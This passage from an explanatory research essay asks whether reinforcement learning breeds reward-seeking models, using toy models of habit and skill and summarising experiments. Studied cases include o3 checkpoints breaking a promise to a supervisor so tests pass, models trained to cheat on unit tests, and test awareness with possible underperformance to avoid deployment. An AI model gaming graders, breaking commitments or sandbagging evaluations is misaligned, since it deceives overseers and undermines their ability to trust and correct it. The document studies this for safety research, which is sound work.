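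Because the other two pulls contain the factor $s(1-s)$, a skill hardly improves when attempts almost always fail or almost always pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability. Every attempt failed, so the gradient was zero throughout.

### One task

Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and 50% of those attempts pass, compared with 30% of the others. These numbers and the calculations based on them are illustrative and do not come from the post.

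| Quantity | Starting value | Pull from one task |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of reasoning about reward, $p$ | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002 |
| Skill when reasoning about reward, $s_r$ | 0.5 | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 |
| Local skill, $s_l$ | 0.3 | 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.208 |

Reasoning about reward helps a good deal in this example, yet the parameter for local skill grows about 105 times faster than the one for the habit. As local skill improves, the skill gap shrinks and training reinforces the habit even less. By the time local skill reaches about 50% and closes the gap, the habit has grown only from 1% to 1.004% of attempts. After that, the gap is negative and training discourages the habit.

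This is close to what Turner expected, because the model learns to do the task long before reasoning about reward becomes common. Premise 3 can therefore be true at the start of training and false later, even if the grader does not change.

The result is different if the task is almost impossible without thinking about the grader. Suppose that ordinary attempts pass 0.1% of the time, and attempts in which the model reasons about reward pass 20% of the time, perhaps because the tests contain a fault that the model can foresee. With $p$ still at 0.01, the pull on the habit is about 0.002 and the pull on local skill is about 0.001, so the habit grows twice as fast even on a single task. Hard tasks whose tests can be passed this way may therefore matter out of proportion to their number.

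*Physics of RL* finds two ways reward-seeking can win on one task. It can start with a skill advantage while local skill improves slowly, or it can start with no advantage and overtake local skill if the skill of reasoning about reward improves fast enough. A commenter thinks the second might happen because a model that reasons about reward tries more strategies and can apply what it learns elsewhere. They also find it quite plausible that narrower drives make the best strategies easier to notice, which would favour local skill instead.

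### Many tasks

Training a model on many tasks at once could reinforce reasoning about reward more strongly, because an update that strengthens this reasoning on one task may also strengthen it on others. Premise 4 depends on this effect, called transfer.

Turner wrote in 2022 that if an agent is trained on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, many of them may reinforce thinking about reward, while each reinforces its own skills only in its own context. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

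Suppose the habit transfers completely between tasks and local skill does not transfer at all. With $N$ tasks like the one in the table, the habit receives $N$ pulls of 0.002 at the start of training, while each local skill receives one pull of 0.208. The total pull on the habit equals the pull on each local skill when $N$ is about 105.

When the pulls are equal at the start, whether the habit spreads depends on whether the skill of reasoning about reward transfers too. If it doesn't, each task's local skill catches up with it at about 50%, and the habit never reaches 2% of attempts. If the skill does transfer, the pull on it is also 105 times larger, at about 0.26, so it improves slightly faster than local skill and stays ahead. The habit then spreads to more than half of all attempts while local skill is still below 60%. The tasks and the initial pull on the habit are the same in both cases.

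The rarer the habit is at first, the more tasks are needed to equalise the initial pulls. If the model initially reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand, it takes about 1,050 tasks. *Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of training environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. In its simulations, the critical diversity rises as the initial habit becomes rarer, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. The post's hypothesis is therefore that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at first.

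In a less uniform version of the simulation, tasks differ in their starting values and transfer is weaker between less similar tasks. The pattern remains if reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as the other skills. The distances between tasks were rescaled to make the simulations manageable, and according to the post, the resulting numbers of environments mean little. Neither those numbers nor the figure of 105 should be taken as a real threshold.

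Some evidence suggests that a general habit can transfer. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, once training had reinforced switching away from a usual method, the habit carried over to rules on which the model had never tried the specific action. However, deciding when to switch methods is a different habit from thinking about a grader, and the result does not show how much local skill would transfer in the same training.

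### General skills, costs and dependence

The word "local" makes the comparison look more favourable to reward-seeking than it is. One commenter on the post observes that arithmetic also transfers well and is not reward-seeking. The same is true of reading an error message carefully, checking a result and searching a large project for the relevant file. All of these skills belong to the branch of the model that does not reason about reward.

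The example is very sensitive to this. Let $\tau$ be the share of each improvement in local skill that carries over to every other task. The initial pulls are then equal when

$$0.00198\,N = 0.2079\,[1 + \tau(N-1)]$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5%, the number of tasks required rises from 105 to about 220. If it is 1%, no number of tasks is enough, because each added task helps local skill more than it helps the habit. A habit that starts at 1% and transfers perfectly can therefore lose to skills that transfer only slightly. Reward-seeking would need a higher starting frequency, a larger skill gap or faster learning to compensate.

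Reasoning about the grader also takes time and text. The post doesn't account for this, though it matters if developers penalise long answers or limit their length. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that following narrow habits is faster than working out what will be rewarded each time.

The commenter who raised arithmetic points out that reinforcement learning could also favour reward-seeking, because learning a separate skill for every task takes a lot of training. If reward-seeking transfers very well and other skills don't, training might converge on it however rare it was at first. This resembles the argument that a single general motive is simpler than many special ones because the network needs fewer weights to represent it.

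The post also treats the two skills as independent, but a model that thinks about its grader and cannot write Python will not pass many Python tests. The post acknowledges this and suggests a better version in which improving local skill also raises $s_r$, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

The commenter draws a different conclusion from the same dependence. If reward-seeking only adds a little to local skill on each task, the model might do better to improve the local skill and save the cost of reasoning about reward. A small extension of the model shows when each of them is right. Suppose that reasoning about the grader rescues a share $g$ of the attempts that would otherwise fail, and that it costs $c$ in score. Then

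$$s_r - s_l = g(1 - s_l) - c$$

With $g = 0.2$ and $c = 0.02$, the gap is 0.12 when local skill is 30%, zero when it is 90%, and negative above that. If $c$ were zero, the gap would always be positive, as the post's improved version implies. With even a small $c$, a model that already does the work well does worse if it thinks about its grader, which agrees with the commenter.

The value of $g$ depends on how well the model can predict what the grader will pass. The post says reward-seeking is always fit in training, but this assumes that the model is intelligent enough and can infer the reward function (premise 2).

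The post describes its other assumptions as possibly unrealistic. Real reasoning does not divide neatly into attempts that are about reward and those that are not, one number cannot describe how strongly a network tends to seek reward, and effects from different tasks may not be additive. The post also assumes that both routes can eventually reach a perfect score, which is wrong if the tests require something that an honest reading of the task would never supply.

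For these reasons the post recommends experiments on small, purpose-built cases rather than fitting the model to existing training runs. Researchers could choose tasks on which thinking about reward gives a known advantage, teach a language model to think about reward at a known rate, and then train it on one task at a time. This would show whether a larger skill gap makes the habit spread faster, and how far the habit and the skills transfer to tasks not used in training. Training on several tasks together would test whether task diversity lets a rarer habit take over.

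### Why equal scores leave motives undetermined

Even a complete success for the toy model would not tell us what a reward-seeking model ultimately wants. The post counts a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Divide $p$ into $p_e$, the probability that the model pursues reward as an end, and $p_m$, the probability that it pursues reward as a means. If both kinds of reasoning lead to the same actions, they have the same success rate, and

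$$R = (p_e + p_m)\,s_r + (1 - p_e - p_m)\,s_l$$

Only the sum $p_e + p_m$ affects the reward. Moving 0.1 from one to the other changes nothing a grader can measure, so the score cannot favour either.

The same problem affects motives that have nothing to do with reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. No one could have told the two aims apart by the score during training.

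In the toy model, a wish to do what the user asked belongs in the branch that doesn't reason about reward, along with memorised tricks and rules of thumb. The name "local skill" doesn't fit this wish well, because an aligned motive can apply to every task. If the tests are sound and the trained model is competent, this motive can earn as much reward as reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues note that, for the same reason, training on a wider range of tasks is not enough to separate reward-seekers from models that do what their developers intended.

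If the score does not decide between two motives, their starting frequencies may. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* works through this case. (Geodesic is a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result.) In its model, each option has a parameter, and the pull on that parameter is the option's probability times its advantage, which here means how far its reward exceeds the average. If motives $a$ and $b$ have probabilities $q_a$ and $q_b$ and earn the same reward $r^*$, and the average reward is $\bar{r}$, then

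$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q_a}{q_b} = (q_a - q_b)(r^* - \bar{r})$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $a$ is more common and both motives do better than average. If an aligned motive guides 10% of attempts, reward-seeking guides 5% and the rest are ineffective, the aligned motive is reinforced twice as strongly and the ratio between them grows beyond two to one. If the starting frequencies are reversed, reward-seeking's lead grows in the same way.

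Geodesic simulated an aligned and a misaligned pattern that behave identically in training but differently outside it. The starting mixture of the two determined which prevailed, while the training scores were the same in every run. These simulations used idealised, smooth updates. When Geodesic instead simulated updates from limited samples, runs that started with two equally common and equally rewarded options ended differently, depending on which option the early samples happened to include.

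A favourable start protects the aligned motive less well if the grader gives something else a higher reward. Geodesic gives faithful work an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and gives cheating a reward of 1. When cheating is rare at first, the model initially learns to do faithful work. But cheating grows as training continues, and under the idealised updates it always becomes dominant eventually. Real training could stop before or after that happens.

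Redwood Research's account of fitness-seeking raises the possibility that a model that pursues reward as a means might come to pursue it as an end. A schemer has to keep track of why it wants reward and when its long-term goal would be better served in another way. If no training task requires that reasoning, the model may lose it and come to seek reward or influence for its own sake. However, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which may make some form of it more likely to arise.

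*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) explains why the difference matters after training. A model that wants a high score may look for new ways to get one as it becomes more capable. A model that cheats equally often in training, but only from a collection of narrow habits, is unlikely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently. The essay adds that selection may not be the main influence on a model's motives, because a model that can reflect on its aims might change them.

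Training can also change what a model believes without changing its motive. An aligned model that returns 6, as the specification implies, loses a point on the faulty test that requires 5. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that the updates might then lead it to believe that the developers wanted the hard-coded answer, without making it want reward. It would then return 5, as a reward-seeker does. If the developers later convinced both models that they did not want hard-coded answers, the model with the false belief should go back to 6, but the reward-seeker should keep returning 5 as long as it expects the test to require it.

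## Evidence that trained models track their graders

Changing a model's beliefs can therefore help show what it is aiming at. Højmark and colleagues gave language models new beliefs about what graders reward and what other people want, set the two in conflict, and measured which belief the models acted on.

The text a model writes before it answers is limited evidence of whether it tracks its grader, because the model can act on a belief it never writes down, or write at length about a grader and then do something unrelated. A transcript also doesn't show what the model would have done with different beliefs.

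### Setting two beliefs in conflict

The experiment uses synthetic document finetuning. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that assume a false claim is true, then train the model under study to predict the text of those documents, much as it was first trained on public writing. Afterwards the model tends to treat the claim as something it knows. According to Højmark and colleagues, earlier work found that claims instilled this way survive hostile questioning and affect how the model performs related tasks.

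Marks and colleagues had used the technique on a similar question in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). As Højmark and colleagues describe it, Marks's team instilled beliefs in models about what reward models prefer, and the models then generalised to behave accordingly. This is evidence of targeting to the extent that the models satisfied preferences they had only read about, because no update could have strengthened those behaviours. But the researchers supplied the beliefs, so the result shows that a model can act on such knowledge, but not how often ordinary training leads it to do so.

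Højmark and colleagues mostly worked with three style choices in the programming language Python. A programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or in a loop that adds one item at a time. Text can go in single or double quotes. When something goes wrong, a program can catch the error and carry on, or stop at once. None of these choices has a correct answer, so a model has little reason to change its style except to match somebody's preference.

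The documents attribute preferences to an OpenAI grader, language model users, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, a fictional European law. In one document, an engineer explains that code with consistent list comprehensions passes 96% of the grader's quality checks. In another, a speaker at a staff meeting quotes OpenAI's chief executive as calling double quotes a commitment. The documents never show an AI adopting a style, because a model could then just imitate that AI.

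In preliminary experiments, each model learned about only one authority, and the results were impossible to interpret. Models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law required list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used list comprehensions. In the same way, a model that aimed only to please its user might adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users like whatever graders reward.

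Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and they prevent it by giving each model two opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy of the same model learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite, the gap is

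$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 90% of tasks and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both authorities and negative for one that followed users instead of the grader.

Percentage points understate changes near the ends of the scale, where a rate has little room to move. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate to log-odds:

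$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the formula above. On this scale, a move from 50% to 60% is as large as a move from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would give an infinite value, so the calculation adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count.

### Checking the method on models with known targets

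To test whether the gap identifies what a model is trying to please, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they gave the original model tasks in which the three authorities wanted different things, told it whose side to take, and kept the attempts that complied. They then rewrote the reasoning to present this loyalty as the model's own aim and trained the model on the rewritten attempts. When asked directly, the three versions named the intended authority in 99%, 82% and 94% of cases, respectively.

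On short Python tasks, the gaps of all three versions favoured the authority they had been trained to please. In the comparison between comprehensions and loops, for example, the version loyal to the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version loyal to users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the loyalty to users had taken hold least firmly. They also found that training had moved the gaps towards users, but not far enough to reverse them.

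That explanation is plausible, but it makes the absolute size of a gap hard to interpret, because a gap in the grader's favour might also arise if the documents about the grader were more convincing. Comparisons between versions of the same model are safer, since all versions read the same documents. Training noise seems to be a smaller problem. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the final rates were between 82% and 86%, although any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents.

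These checks show that the method can detect targeting that somebody has deliberately trained into a model. But Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of training on examples probably instils surface patterns, which may be easier to detect than a disposition developed over long reinforcement learning.

### Four checkpoints of o3

OpenAI's o3 went through a long period of reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues obtained four checkpoints of the model's weights, saved at different points in that period. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these also involved a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a report, but they measured only the style of the code.

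The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or European law. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000 in all three comparisons. For the pairs without a grader, the probabilities were 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98, and the changes were smaller. So later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

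The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of practical programming exercises the probabilities ranged only from 0.60 to 0.81. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

This is evidence of targeting, because a change in belief about the grader changed what the model did. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the growth:

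- Later checkpoints mention the content of the documents more often in their reasoning. The growth remained when the researchers kept only answers that recalled an authority's preference correctly. But on the ten added sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers, so the comparison rests on few cases.
- Later checkpoints might reason for longer and so have more opportunity to remember the documents. The gap still grew among answers of similar length.
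- A model with more training might find it more believable that graders care about code style than that executives do. Asked to rate the documents, the late checkpoint found those about all four authorities slightly less realistic than the early one did. The researchers treat this as weak evidence.
- Graders may be closer in meaning to programming than executives are, and a better programmer might think of them more readily. A comparison between the grader and Python's official style guide would test this directly, but the researchers have not run it.

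The style results may also partly measure which authority the models recall while programming. Their reasoning mentions the grader's preferences far more often than those of any other authority, which hardly appear. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader rewards single quotes, fails to recall that the leadership wants double quotes, and uses single quotes. It is targeting the grader, but it isn't knowingly defying anyone. When asked directly, the checkpoints could usually state the other authority's preference too.

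Højmark and colleagues list other limits. The tasks were mostly short, and models recalled the documents less reliably in complex ones. An untested authority, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than the grader does. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that training on the documents had failed.

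### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than the choice of quotation marks. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish some code, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The model can then keep the promise and leave the code unfinished, or break the promise and finish the code.

For this test, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about tasks that a constraint makes impossible to complete honestly. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise and the log-odds gaps calculated from those shares.

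| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at about the same high rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion barely changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest in nine cases out of ten. One would expect this of a model that already assumed completion would score best. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered its rate of broken promises well below the starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about promises simply made honesty more prominent.

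The late checkpoint's results are stronger evidence of targeting than the style results, partly because the model's reasoning sometimes mentions both what the leadership wants and what the grader rewards. In one transcript, the model recalls that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, observes that the grader's tests will fail unless it uses the tool, and breaks the promise. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was. In a second task, where a model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a regulatory report, changing the beliefs again had little effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

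The low figure of 9% matters as much as the high one because an ordinary honesty test could have given the late checkpoint an excellent score if the model had believed honesty was being graded. But all the o3 results come from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues accept that other runs could differ.

### Models that learned to cheat on tests

As Turner's objection implies, reward hacking need not involve any thought about reward. Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to cheat on the tests instead of solving the tasks. We can use these models to check whether cheating goes together with a more general interest in the grader.

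Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the unmodified originals the same documents about code style. They then measured the gap for list comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three rivals to the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap rose from 33 points in the original to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. These results agree with Redwood's separate impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5 did.

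The documents contain nothing about cheating on tests, and a habit of cheating would not lead a model to write list comprehensions. The larger gap is therefore evidence that training on exploitable tests strengthened targeting in general. The result held on most of the other tasks. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task, where one of the three styles hardly ever appeared and the estimates were very uncertain.

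The same gpt-oss-120b model also had a habit that served no purpose. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked it in an ordinary chat which coding style users preferred, a fact it had just learned from documents. In 23 of 96 attempts it gave no usable answer, typically trying instead to search a code repository or the web, although the chat provided neither. Højmark and colleagues interpret this as a leftover from training, in which the model had learned to look for information about the grader. A model targeting a good score would have answered the question. Belief-driven targeting and rote habits can evidently exist in the same model, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

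### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader rewards would take far fewer resources. In one toy environment, the user asks for an odd number, and a stray block of data after the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a late o3 checkpoint reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. This is a simple case of targeting, since the model followed the stated reward instead of the user's request.

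In variants of this environment, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was encoded in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable. It also followed the hint in some attempts after the instructions said emphatically that nobody wanted it to.

The results were less consistent when Højmark and colleagues put the conflicts over coding style into prompts. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader wherever the statement appeared, but the late one did not always favour it more. When the statement was in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. When it was in the higher-ranking messages that developers use to instruct a model, the gaps were larger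 at the early checkpoint.

These results conflict with those from the documents. Højmark and colleagues think that the late checkpoint more often suspects a test and reasons at length about what the tester wants, which obscures the effect of the stated preference. It is also worse at following instructions in general. They concede that the visible signals would look much the same if reward-seeking had not increased. They trust the documents more partly because the documents show the increase they expected, but a sceptic might not share that expectation. The pairs without a grader are better support, because they changed much less over the same training.

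The clearest cases of suspicion came from gpt-5.5, a later, safety-trained OpenAI model. It sided with the grader when the developer's message described the conflict. When the user's message described it, the result depended on a short label that encouraged the model to think about hidden purposes. The two gaps in the grader's favour were 19 and 40 points without the label, and −9 and −5 with it. In one attempt the model wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" It sometimes recognised the prompt as a test of its preferences and then submitted code in the style that the stated grader disliked.

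gpt-5.5's choices against the stated grader could be an example of reward-seeking, even though they seem to count against it. In another transcript, a model concludes that it should choose the users' style because that is what graders will reward. Such a model rejects the grader described in the prompt to please the one it believes is actually scoring it. Alternatively, gpt-5.5 may put its developer's wishes first, or give little weight to claims in a user's message. Its choices show that it can identify a test, which is part of tracking, but they do not establish what it was targeting.

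Models rarely voiced such suspicions about beliefs that came from documents. Automated graders searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model thought the information had been planted. The researchers reviewed the most suspicious answers by hand and found one such case. A model could have had doubts without writing them down, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models.

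### How reasoning about feedback grew

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), examined what o3 wrote during the same period of training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

Metagaming became more common over the training run, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. OpenAI also counted a narrower kind, in which the model remarks that it is in an alignment test. These remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in alignment tests, although the training had included no alignment tasks, and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming, which rose steadily in one scenario while the amount of reasoning stayed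 about the same.

The model also used words such as "scoreboard", "watchers" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to whatever was scoring or observing it from outside the scenario. The same words recurred in quite different tasks, which suggests that the model had formed a general idea of a grader rather than only a separate idea for each kind of test.

Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about the evaluation. In one scenario, the model takes a question-and-answer test after learning that a score above a certain threshold will prevent its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased substantially over training in this version, but not in a reversed version where a score *below* the threshold would prevent deployment. In the reversed version, answering well serves both the score and deployment, so the model has little to work out. This fits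 the idea that thinking about a grader takes effort and is worthwhile only when it could change the decision. But a rule that punishes good answers is also strange, which may have prompted the model to reason about what the test was for.

Much of this reasoning falls short of tracking, which requires accurate expectations. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise an alignment test but wrongly expect to be rewarded for following every instruction, when the test is designed to reward refusing dangerous ones. It gives no rate for such mistakes. In another scenario, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had earlier submitted privately. Over training, it considered a growing range of hypotheses about what would be rewarded, so it was evidently trying to track a grader. This had no clear effect on its behaviour, and the share of misaligned actions ended close to where it had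 started.

The model did, however, search its surroundings for an assumed grader more often as training went on. In their own tests of reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found such searches in roughly a quarter to a third of the samples where o3 checkpoints could run commands, and more often in the late checkpoint. The model searches to learn what the grader checks, but searching doesn't mean it has decided to act on what it finds.

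OpenAI also reports that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low over this part of the run, which complicates the argument about training. If thinking about the grader raised scores mainly by exposing faults in tests, successful hacking should have become more common as the habit spread. The reasoning might instead have helped with honest work, for example by making the model consider requirements that the task left vague. It might also have accompanied successful attempts without contributing to them. OpenAI did not measure whether attempts with metagaming scored better than those without it, so premise 3, that predicting verdicts raises the score, remains untested here.

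Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects on metagaming. Between the end of the capabilities run and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in a scenario built around an impossible programming task. In a scenario where a high score prevents deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In a scenario about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in that last scenario had learned to behave well for better reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

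### Signals inside the network

Researchers can look for unwritten reasoning in a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic has done this for two Claude models and described the findings in their system cards, the published reports on their testing. Højmark and colleagues summarise both sets of findings.

A monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A model needs this kind of awareness to track its grader, but the figure does not show whether the model's expectations about the grader were accurate or affected its answers.

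Claude Fable 5's activations distinguished training environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. Both this distinction and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders grew stronger during training. Anthropic then used steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of activations while the network runs. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

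If the representation was specific to the grader, this is evidence of targeting, since the model acted differently when the representation was weakened. It is also the most direct support for premise 3 among these results, because the weakening lowered the model's reward. But the same activations might also help the model understand what a task requires, in which case weakening them would harm its ordinary competence too. Højmark and colleagues classify the findings for both Claude models as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

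### Reward as an end or a means

None of these results establishes that a model wants reward as a final goal, because a model that seeks the grader's approval as a means to something else would produce the same gap. Statements in a model's reasoning do not settle the question either. In one scenario, the late o3 checkpoint wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." Taken literally, that describes a final goal, but one sentence from a long and wandering piece of reasoning is weak evidence. OpenAI warns that it may be hard to classify metagaming definitively as a means or an end.

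A better test would make a high score conflict with another aim. The scenario in which a high score prevents deployment comes close. A model aiming only for a good score would answer as well as it could, while a model aiming to be deployed would have a reason to answer badly. Misaligned behaviour occurred in 1.7% of samples at the end of the capabilities run and in 10.8% with the released o3. OpenAI judges that the released model was at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or capabilities. In those samples, the model apparently gave more weight to its future than to its test score. That would be a form of fitness-seeking other than seeking reward on the task, though a model might also underperform because it guessed that a hidden grader would reward it for doing so.

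The experiments also do not show how these dispositions depend on the quality of the grader, because neither Højmark and colleagues nor OpenAI varied how consistent the graders were. The synthetic documents changed which style the grader rewarded, but they always described a grader that rewarded that style systematically. The o3 checkpoints come from one run, with no parallel run in which the same tasks had noisier scores. It is therefore unclear whether consistent grading caused the growth in targeting during that run, or whether it would have happened with less reliable graders too.

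## What noise in the grader changes

Whether a noisier grader would produce less reward-seeking depends mostly on what kind of mistakes it makes. Chance makes natural selection imprecise, and a grader that often gives the wrong score might likewise reduce reward-seeking by being too unreliable to aim at.

### Luck in evolution

In any finite population, some gene variants become more common by chance. Biologists call this genetic drift. Suppose that a population has $N$ animals, each with two copies of a gene, and that a mutation creates a single copy of a new variant. If the variant has no effect on reproduction, it is as likely as any other copy to be the one whose descendants eventually replace all the rest, so its chance of taking over is $1/(2N)$. If each copy raises its carrier's reproduction by a fraction $s$, a formula that Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the chance as approximately

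$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-4Ns}}$$

Among 10,000 animals, a new variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population. That is 400 times the chance of a variant with no effect, but the useful variant still usually disappears, most often while it has only a few carriers, which can all die young.

In a population of ten, the variant with the 1% advantage spreads to the whole population 6.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a variant with no effect and 4.1% for one with a 1% disadvantage. Selection makes little difference at this size. As a rule of thumb, it outweighs chance only when the advantage is clearly larger than $1/(2N)$, which is 5% for ten animals and 0.005% for 10,000. The advantage from a slight tendency to track fitness, minus its costs, would have had to exceed the same threshold.

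Unequal reproduction raises the threshold an advantage must exceed for selection to outweigh drift. Waples (2023) points out in *Partitioning variance in reproductive success, within years and across lifetimes* that variance in individuals' reproductive success strongly influences the rate of drift and the scope for selection. In a stable population of $N$ individuals who average two offspring with variance $V$, drift is about as strong as in an idealised population of size $4N/(V+2)$. This size equals $N$ when $V$ is 2 but falls to a fifth of $N$ when $V$ is 18, which makes the threshold five times higher.

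Much of this variance would exist even if no individual were better than any other. *Lifetime reproductive output* calculates the variance for the eastern hemlock from a model in which trees at the same stage of life have the same chances. The average tree leaves 1.42 offspring, but the standard deviation is 37.5. The difference between trees that die small and the few that grow large and reproduce accounts for 99.9% of the variance.

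Luck in survival matters less where most people live through their fertile years. *Beyond R 0* models the Swedish population and finds that differences in lifespan accounted for 36.5% of the random variation in lifetime reproduction in 1891 and 0.6% in 2001. The rest of the variation came from luck in whether a birth happened at a given age.

By a rough comparison with the hemlock figures, an attempt scored by even a rather noisy grader is far more informative than a tree's lifetime. A botanist would have to follow about 557,000 hemlocks of each of two types until they died to establish, at two standard errors, that one type leaves 10% more offspring than the other. An AI developer needs about 800 attempts with each of two ways of working to establish that one passes 55% of the time and the other 50%, also a 10% difference. If the grader wrongly passes 10% of bad attempts and wrongly fails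 20% of good ones, the number rises to about 1,600.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares genetic drift to the randomness that comes from using a finite group of attempts for each update. An unhelpful habit may appear by chance in the attempts that pass. These fluctuations would occur even with an error-free grader, but they shrink with the square root of the group's size, so groups of 64 have half the fluctuation of groups of 16. A habit is harder to lose than a mutation, because a policy normally keeps some small probability of a rare habit and can produce it again in a later batch.

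### How random errors change an update

Let $f$ be the probability that a grader passes a wrong answer and $m$ the probability that it fails a right one. If these errors are random, right answers outscore wrong ones on average by

$$J = 1 - f - m$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. The training program also divides scores by their standard deviation $\sigma$ within the group, so in a large group the advantage of right answers over wrong ones is

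$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of attempts that pass. (This $\sigma$ is unrelated to the sigmoid in the toy model of reward-seeking.)

If half of the answers are wrong and the grader is perfect, $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5 and the advantage is $1/0.5 = 2$. With $f = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, the share of answers that pass is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.497. $J$ is 0.7, so the advantage falls to about 1.41. The average update still points in the right direction, but with roughly 70% of its former strength. The same errors reduce the advantage more on a hard task. If 90% of the answers are wrong, it falls from 3.33 to 1.86, because slightly more than half of the answers that pass are now wrong.

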